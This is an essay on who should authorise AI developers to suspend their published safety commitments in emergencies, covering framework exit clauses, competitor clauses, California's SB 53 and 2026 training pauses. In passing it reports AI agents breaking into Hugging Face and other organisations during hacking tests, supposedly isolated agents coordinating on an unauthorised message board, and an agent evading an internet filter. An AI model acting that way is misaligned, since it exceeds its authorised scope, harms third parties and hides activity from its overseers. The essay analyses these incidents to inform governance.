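# Who Should Decide When an AI Developer May Suspend Its Published Safety Commitments in an Emergency

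## What it means to suspend a safety commitment in an emergency

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, which safeguards it will apply when it finds them, and who in the company decides. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

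A published safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety. Events can make a commitment look unwise. For example, a company may have promised to restrict access to a model that could help doctors in an epidemic. Someone then has to decide whether the company may suspend the commitment, and for how long.

### If this capability, then these safeguards

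Most frameworks rest on what the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. In Carnegie's example, the "tripwire" is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can alter to remove its refusals) where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

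Developers can't conclusively test whether a model is dangerous, because that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. They use easier tests instead and try to act early. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It designed the tests to trigger below the level of capability it considered dangerous, with a sixfold buffer. If a test triggered, the company would apply the next level of safeguards, provided they were ready. Otherwise, it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready.

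Someone must still judge whether a commitment's condition has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a recent case. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met a threshold in its policy, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a reader would have to ask Anthropic whether the safeguards were now due.

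The promised response has also changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for ambitious security research, full logging of critical AI development work, and a published risk report that an outsider reviews at that threshold. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic declines to promise them on its own.

Most of these texts began as voluntary commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to write them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*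 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Stelling and colleagues also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The frameworks repeatedly use phrases like "may consider" for the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. A developer that has promised only to consider pausing can continue development in an emergency without suspending any commitment.

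### Suspension, amendment, breach and exception

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model until outside experts have spent two weeks trying to misuse it. An epidemic breaks out, and a public health agency asks for the new model on the third day of testing.

The developer would be suspending its commitment if it announced that it was setting the promise aside for thirty days, for this agency only, after which the two-week rule would apply again. The commitment would remain its stated policy throughout. If the developer instead rewrote the promise to require only three days of testing, with no undertaking to restore the two weeks, it would be amending the commitment. If it simply handed over the model and left the text alone, it would be breaching the commitment. And if the framework had always allowed early access for public health bodies, the developer would be keeping its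 promise by using a built-in exception.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included an exception that let the company give a small group of vetted users access to dangerous capabilities they needed for legitimate work, such as biology for cancer research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company amended its commitments in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause whether or not other developers did.

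Clear cases of suspension are much harder to find. The closest in version 3.4 is a provision for temporary deviations from the safeguards described in Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic commits to disclosing noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. Because the reports come out every three to six months, the public could learn of a deviation well after it had ended.

A suspension can also be hard to tell from an amendment. The emergency clause in the 2023 policy, which allows the framework's requirements to be loosened in an emergency, is part of the procedure for updating the document and sets no date for the old rules to return, so an outsider would have had trouble telling which of the two a loosening under it was.

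A developer can get around any emergency clause by amending the policy that contains it. Even a clause that requires government consent, an outside opinion and an expiry date does not restrain a developer that can get the same result by editing the document. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the changes tightened oversight, such as one that gave the Trust the power to request external reviews, while others loosened it, such as the July cut in the number of employees who must receive the fully unredacted risk reports.

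There is a serious case for keeping safety commitments easy to amend. The person who led the drafting of version 3, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that AI changes fast and that a rigid promise can bind a company to something that no longer helps safety. The essay argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, and that readers should judge each change on its merits. It also says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and concedes that the company bears responsibility for the impression that it could not. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes more harshly that nothing in the new version is a commitment.

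People can judge a change on its merits only if they can see it and know the reasons for it. Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length. But when xAI revised its framework in 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that "would" had become "may" in several places, without clear justification. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately had become a statement that the company may do so. A suspension is easier to judge because the old text remains the standard, and a developer that fails to return to it can be expected to explain why. Any rule about suspensions must therefore also cover amendments that loosen the same commitments, or developers will avoid the rule by amending instead.

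### Loosening the rules and stopping the system

People who write about AI emergencies usually have in mind an emergency stop, an order to halt or restrict an AI system, which tightens safety requirements rather than loosening them as a suspension does. The 2023 policy used the word "emergency" for both. In one passage, a rogue state's reckless AI programme might justify substantially loosening the rules. In another, a "safety emergency" arises when a model already on sale proves more dangerous than tests had indicated, and the company must quickly add safeguards and stop taking new customers.

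Most current legislative proposals concern the power to stop AI development or release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting regulators block releases, and even internal training and deployment, when they judge the risk unacceptable. Critics argue about how hard such a power should be to use. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected that a draft bill from the company seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block anything. Neither the proposals nor the criticism settles who may switch off a safeguard.

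A regulator that wrongly stops a model deprives customers of a service and the developer of revenue, and may delay useful research, but it can usually lift the order a week later. Wrongly suspending a safety commitment may do harm that nobody can reverse, such as letting someone steal the model's weights. But a stop that cuts off hospitals' defences during a cyberattack could also do permanent damage, and a suspension that only delays a report is easy to put right. Wrongly refusing a suspension can do similar harm to wrongly stopping a model, since people go without a model that would have helped them.

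Delay also has different effects when the decision is whether to suspend a safety commitment rather than whether to halt an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof leave society exposed. Someone considering a halt faces this dilemma, but while someone considers a suspension, the safeguards stay in place. Arguments for giving a regulator a fast power to halt AI systems therefore don't automatically support a fast power to release developers from their commitments.

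### What a developer might call an emergency

The claim that has received the most attention is that a rival is about to release a dangerous system. A passage that loosens requirements for this reason is called a competitor clause. The usual argument for such a clause relies on marginal risk, which is the risk a developer's action adds to what others already create. Anthropic has warned that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It added in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen.

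Competition is an unusual emergency because it may never end, and the evidence about it may stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, according to the lead drafter's essay, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. If a developer knows this little about its own models, it will rarely know more about a competitor's. A suspension based on rivalry could need renewing month after month, until it was in effect an amendment.

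An attack or an epidemic is a better fit because the danger comes from outside, it has a beginning and probably an end, and the restricted model might help to fight it. The knowledge of biology that makes a model dangerous to sell freely could also speed up work on a vaccine. A developer can meet part of this need without suspending anything, by writing an exception for vetted users in advance. An emergency decision is then needed only for cases that nobody foresaw or users that nobody had vetted.

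A government may also demand that a developer drop a safeguard in a war or crisis. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that the Pentagon asked Anthropic whether its model could launch missiles autonomously to shoot down other missiles, and that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defence. The report came during a wider standoff between the two over safeguards, in the same week that Anthropic loosened its policy. Gizmodo said it was possible, even likely, that the company would have loosened the policy anyway, but outsiders could not be sure. Such a case complicates proposals for government to approve suspensions, since the government is the party requesting one.

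A developer may also need to make an urgent repair that cannot wait for normal review. Suppose someone finds a trick that makes a model give weapons advice, and the fix changes a safeguard that outside experts are supposed to test before release. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to patch such holes promptly and suggested doing so within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. In the same policy, it expected many dozens of hours of expert testing per topic before it deployed its more dangerous models. If a patched system counted as a new deployment, these two commitments could conflict. The number of repairs also matters. Mathur reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Most such fixes presumably affect no published commitment, but if even one in a hundred did, an outside decider would face about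 180 requests.

### Who might decide

Little has been written directly about this choice. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policy with government guidance, notes that Anthropic's policy mentioned communicating with governments only in the bad-actor case, but its recommendation is about when companies should alert the authorities to risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares safety frameworks with China's emergency-response system and finds that they closely align with the parts of that system that deal with preparation. This is useful background, but it addresses a different problem. Most of the relevant experience has to come from emergency stops, other dangerous industries and constitutional law, and it needs to be adapted to this choice.

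The decision to suspend a commitment could rest with the developer, an external reviewer, a regulator or a court. Within the developer, the chief executive, the board or a special officer could make it. An external reviewer is a person or body outside the developer's chain of command that examines its decisions, whether or not it can block them.

Whoever decides must first be able to act quickly in an emergency. Anthropic asks the external reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, which is reasonable for a long document but far too slow during an attack. A decider also needs information, and no candidate has all of it. The developer knows its model best, while a government may know far more about a hostile state's AI programme. The decider must also be competent to interpret that information. Anthropic looks for reviewers who know how safety tests can mislead, for instance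 when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims.

Independence means that the decider neither gains nor loses from the decision. Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and it avoids teams whose success depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar firms. A developer deciding for itself fails this test almost by definition. Accountability means that someone can make the decider explain the decision afterwards and bear the consequences of a bad one.

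The last quality is the power to enforce a decision, because a refusal has little effect if the developer can go ahead anyway. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer may publish its disagreement with a risk report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily still decide whether to deploy.

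## Checking what the developer's own policy allows, and whether the developer should decide

Anyone judging a suspension should start by reading the developer's own safety framework. It may allow the company to loosen a safeguard without calling it a suspension, and this provision may be in a footnote.

### Reading a framework for its exits

An exit is any passage that lets the developer do less than it promised. For each exit, a reader needs to find out what triggers it, who approves it, what the company must publish and when the old rule returns. Suppose a framework says only that the chief executive may shorten testing in an emergency. This establishes who approves the change, but it also lets the chief executive decide what counts as an emergency. The company doesn't have to tell anyone outside, and the shorter testing could continue for years.

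Sections of a policy that have nothing to do with emergencies can also give the developer a way out of its commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and a developer that interprets a commitment narrowly enough may never need to suspend it. In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic said it would consider switching off its tools for detecting harmful use in a few extremely low-risk projects involving its own staff, negotiated case by case.

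Definitions need the closest reading, because a small edit can change what a standard covers. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves its security standard for more dangerous models had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and put the standard into effect for the first time that same month.

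Anthropic argued that the danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the model's refusals was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning may well be right, but a company that had failed to finish its insider protections in time could have made the same edit, and an outsider would have struggled to tell the difference.

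### Anthropic's exits from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic wrote its only true emergency clause, a narrow one, in 2023. The company could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI was useful in the defence. Anthropic would have to consult government authorities, though it would not need their permission, and present its case publicly "to the extent possible".

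The clause appears in the rules for updating the policy, so the board would presumably have had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and then approve the loosening. Those rules also required Anthropic to record any update in the document before acting on it, which would have given outsiders some notice but caused some delay in a real crisis.

A commercial rival's recklessness wouldn't have been enough. In another footnote, Anthropic explained that it measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. The company could relax its safeguards if dangerous information became easier to find in general or if defences improved, but not because a competitor had released a dangerous language model, since doing so would encourage a race to the bottom.

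The versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026 reversed this. Anthropic said, again in a footnote, that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It justified this by appealing to marginal risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. It did not promise to restore the safeguards if the other developer improved its protections.

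The same versions contained a more useful provision for urgent problems. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. These measures might include blocking certain responses, switching to a weaker model for questions in one field, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security.

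A developer that replaces a safeguard with an equally strong one doesn't have to suspend any commitments. Such replacements would cover many of the urgent repairs a developer is likely to need. The weakness is that the two officers who wanted the substitute also judged whether it was equivalent, although they had to share their plan with the board and the Trust.

Version 3.4 has no emergency clause, but it does have a procedure for relying on marginal risk, which is stricter than the old footnote. Anthropic must first conclude that the risk from AI across the industry is high. Its risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what the company has done to warn the public and push for regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible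 Scaling Officer approve a risk report and tell the board and the Trust afterwards. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

This gives the Trust a veto, but only over the report. The board can amend the policy after just consulting the Trust, so it could abolish the veto against the Trust's wishes. The executives also have some influence over whether the veto applies, since they can justify a decision mainly on other grounds. Anthropic publishes risk reports only every three to six months, and the text does not make clear who must approve if the executives want to rely on marginal risk between reports.

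Version 3.4 also gives Anthropic two smaller ways to depart from the safeguards it has described. For ongoing changes, Anthropic says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that they do not significantly increase risk. It explicitly contrasts these with temporary changes, which have no stated limit on how much danger they may add. A developer is most likely to want a temporary change in an emergency.

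The other exit is in one of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay. If the company has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Although the promise applies only when there is clear evidence, a change of belief is enough to end it, so a rumour about a rival's training run could release the company.

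Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic's own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that case.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and three other frameworks

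The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

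Publicly acknowledging a deviation is better than deviating quietly. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a developer that argues from marginal risk has already persuaded itself that it adds little risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but it makes OpenAI's standard depend on that of the least careful developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still comply. The clause also has no expiry date, so OpenAI could keep the lower standard after the rival had improved.

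A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action. The chief executive, or a designee, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group can supply expertise and written objections, but it has little independence because the company's leadership appoints its members.

This clause may not last. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that in many cases dated from 2023. OpenAI was still using the existing framework two weeks later. Its *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, classified the new model Astra under that framework and linked to the announcement of the 2025 edition. Anyone relying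 on the four conditions should check whether the rewrite has replaced them.

The staff behind the sign-off can also change. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a company can reorganise an internal safety body whenever it likes, including during an emergency.

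The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* have no comparable list of conditions. The table compares the passages in each that could allow the company to loosen its commitments. The companies revise these documents often, so a reader dealing with a current case should check the edition in force.

| 2025 edition | What leaves room to loosen | Who decides | When the old rule returns |
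|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Governance bodies inside Google | No date |
| Meta | The strictest response applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome | A leadership team | No date |
| xAI | The company may release a model despite a poor result on a risk test if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, for example because defenders gain more than attackers | Staff whom the company assigns as "risk owners" for each area of danger | No date |

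Under Meta's wording, a safeguard can weaken without anyone deciding to suspend it. Once another developer offers the same dangerous ability, Meta's model is no longer unique in enabling it, and the strictest response may stop applying, with no announcement to examine or decision to appeal. A rule that covers only declared suspensions would miss this, so whoever writes the rule should also ask developers to report when a competitor's release has changed how they classify a model.

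### Speed and knowledge

The best reason to let the developer decide is that its staff are already watching the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026. Software flags suspicious behaviour by the company's models for automated investigators, and OpenAI says it designed the monitoring to issue an alert within 30 minutes. An engineer who receives that alert can change a safeguard within the hour. An outside body would first have to learn of the problem and then find someone to explain the system.

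Developers also have evidence that nobody else has. OpenAI's pre-release tests of Astra suggested that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it had paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the level until September 1. A regulator without access to the early results would have had no reason to act in the first days of August.

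The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how far a developer's knowledge of its own systems can fall short. On July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

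If OpenAI had wanted to relax its rules for isolated testing on July 15, its staff could have said in good faith that they knew of no escape, even though their own agents had begun one four days earlier. The victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was the source.

Similarly, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests went back to April, so some of the evidence may have been in the company's records for months.

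A developer could fairly reply that an outside reviewer would have noticed even less, which is probably true of anyone who only read the company's reports. Developers have also improved since July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power, a substantial amount for a company whose main constraint is computing. But better monitoring doesn't remove the problem. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, one reason Amodei gave for slowing down was that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the technology.

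Developers also struggle to interpret tests that they run themselves. Two weeks before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Subjective assessments give a developer more room to reach a convenient answer. The developer's knowledge is a strong reason to make it supply the evidence for a suspension quickly, but a weaker reason to let it judge that evidence alone.

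### The developer's interest in the outcome

A developer that suspends a safety commitment usually gains time, money or ground on a rival, while much of the added risk falls on other people. Developers know about this incentive. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that worsens AI's risks.

A developer that judges its own compliance can be honest about its lapses and still be lenient. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had completed one set of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests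 from three months to six and dropped the specific buffer from the policy.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders would probably never have found a three-day delay. Its reasons were also sensible, because rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But after missing the requirements, Anthropic itself judged how serious the lapses were and relaxed the rules, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the lapses were minor.

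The February 2026 rewrite is a much larger test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the evidence on biological risk remained inconclusive, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The company said that it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

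Two of Anthropic's leaders defended the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, defended the change in the essay on rigid promises discussed earlier. Their arguments are serious, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the world may lose that developer's safety research and its influence on the rest of the industry.

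Critics doubted that the company should draw this conclusion itself. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that AI companies had resisted binding rules while asking the public to trust them, and had then dropped their own promises. Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded that the new version contained no real commitments. In December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company. He wrote that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard for outsiders to see.

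The timing supports the critics. Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by citing a situation that it still said had not arisen in July 2026. The 2023 emergency clause would have required a reckless actor, an imminent catastrophe and a consultation with government. By amending the policy instead, Anthropic avoided having to show that an emergency existed.

In Anthropic's defence, it changed its policy in public and before it had reached the capability levels that worried it most. A developer that waits until its new model is ready to declare an emergency gives outsiders much less chance to object. The new version of the policy also requires regular risk reports, which people can read and criticise.

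An independent decider might have approved at least part of the rewrite. Releasing a company from a security standard that nobody can meet is reasonable, but it doesn't require the company to abandon its promise to pause. The decider could have approved the first change and asked for better evidence before approving the second. A developer that decides for itself has little reason to look for the narrowest change that would solve its problem.

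Internal bodies can reduce this conflict of interest. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, so they are better placed than the board to refuse a profitable suspension. Employees can also help, because under version 3.4 Anthropic must give at least 200 of them the full risk reports, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. If a staff report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. An outside party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

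But the annual check does not cover whether the decisions were sound. An employee who reports a violation relies on the company to investigate it. The board, which makes the final decision on amendments, now answers to public shareholders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, then fell to around $1.3 trillion. Directors who refuse a suspension in such a period may have to explain to shareholders why a competitor got ahead.

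### Who ends a pause

Developers paused some of their own work several times in 2026, which is the best evidence that they will make sacrifices for safety. But a pause adds a precaution, so these pauses are little evidence of how a developer would handle a request to loosen its safety commitments. Deciding to end a pause is closer to deciding to suspend a commitment, because in both cases someone who wants to continue the work has to judge whether it is safe enough.

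OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra on August 7. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced further measures in response to Astra and the Hugging Face incident. The company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

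OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

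OpenAI did not necessarily restart too early in August. The run that went wrong in September may have been a different one, and the company did stop it. But within about a month after OpenAI finished raising its security requirements, an agent had found a way round one of its controls. OpenAI itself had set the requirements, decided that its work met them and restarted the training. An outside check on whether the controls worked would have been most useful just before the restart, when a delay of a few days would have added relatively little to the pause.

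Anthropic announced its pause on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposed principles for legislation. The company stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei called the training delay a precaution and said no incident had caused it. Anthropic used the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and set up computing systems that would better protect its models' weights from theft. Amodei described the delays as costly, and they came less than two weeks after the company went public.

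Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build later ones. The wait is meant to slow a process in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time, but the limit it set for itself is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends. An emergency would probably increase the pressure to choose a convenient limit.

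Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, so the company will judge its own progress. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would ordinarily decide when to lift the pause on releases, because version 3.4 of the company's policy gives them the final decision on deployment. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access close to an employee's, but its policy does not give them a veto. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that also depends entirely on the company's own judgment.

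A restart condition can depend on observable facts instead of the developer's beliefs. OpenAI required teams to move Astra work onto systems that met a higher security standard, and an outsider with access could check whether a team had done so. Nobody can check in the same way whether a company is "satisfied" or "confident". Even if a developer has to act alone in the first hours of an emergency, it can write down which observable facts would require it to restore a safeguard before it loosens that safeguard. Someone else could then tell whether those facts had occurred, even if the developer was reluctant to check.

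## Checking what the law requires of a developer that departs from its policy

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Anyone planning a suspension now needs to know whether the law forbids it, how soon the developer must disclose it, and whether an official must approve it first.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

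The central duty in the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is that a "large frontier developer" must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.

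The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of model weights, but the legislature left almost all of the content to the developer. For example, a company must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the act sets no minimum number of days for their work. If the company promises two weeks of outside testing, it is legally required to provide two weeks. A careful company that promises specific measures therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises only to consider them, which gives developers a reason to make the weaker promise.

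A developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act does not specify whether a safeguard left off for ten days is one violation or ten. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and he may not know that a safeguard is off unless somebody tells him. The act therefore protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to him.

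### The nearest thing to an emergency exception

SB 53 does not excuse a developer from following its framework in an emergency such as a war, an epidemic or a cyberattack, and it gives no state official the power to grant a waiver.

The act's good-faith defence covers only statements. A developer that wrongly claims to be following its framework does not violate the act if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable under the circumstances. The defence does not apply to switching off a promised safeguard, even for good reasons, although those reasons might reduce the penalty.

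A developer may also redact its published documents to protect public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. During an attack, it could use a redaction to keep the attackers from learning which safeguard was off. It would still have to describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The federal government can create a much larger exception. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. Suppose a Pentagon contract requires a model that does not refuse a certain kind of request, and the developer's framework requires it to refuse. The contract would prevail even without an emergency, and California would have no say. The developer would have helped create its own exemption by signing the contract.

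### A safeguard switched off on Monday

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its framework to screen every biology question put to its model. During an epidemic, hospitals complain that the screening blocks urgent work. The developer switches it off for them on Monday, January 4, 2027, and plans to restore it two weeks later.

If the chief executive simply orders the suspension, the developer is in breach from Monday unless its framework already allows an exception for hospitals. Publishing an explanation within 30 days would not help, because the act's 30-day rule covers changes to a framework, not departures from it. A suspension, unlike an amendment, is therefore lawful only if the framework provides for it.

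The developer can avoid this by amending the framework first. SB 53 lets it make a material modification and then publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days. On Monday it could adopt an amendment that exempts hospitals until January 18, and it would have until February 3 to publish. If it waited until then, the public would learn of the exemption 16 days after screening had resumed.

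The Attorney General could object that an unpublished amendment doesn't count, because the act requires a developer to comply with its published framework, and until February 3 that framework would still promise screening. The developer would reply that the 30-day deadline for publishing a change makes sense only if the change can take effect before publication. The developer's reading seems more natural, but the act does not settle the point, and publishing the amendment on the day it is made would remove the doubt.

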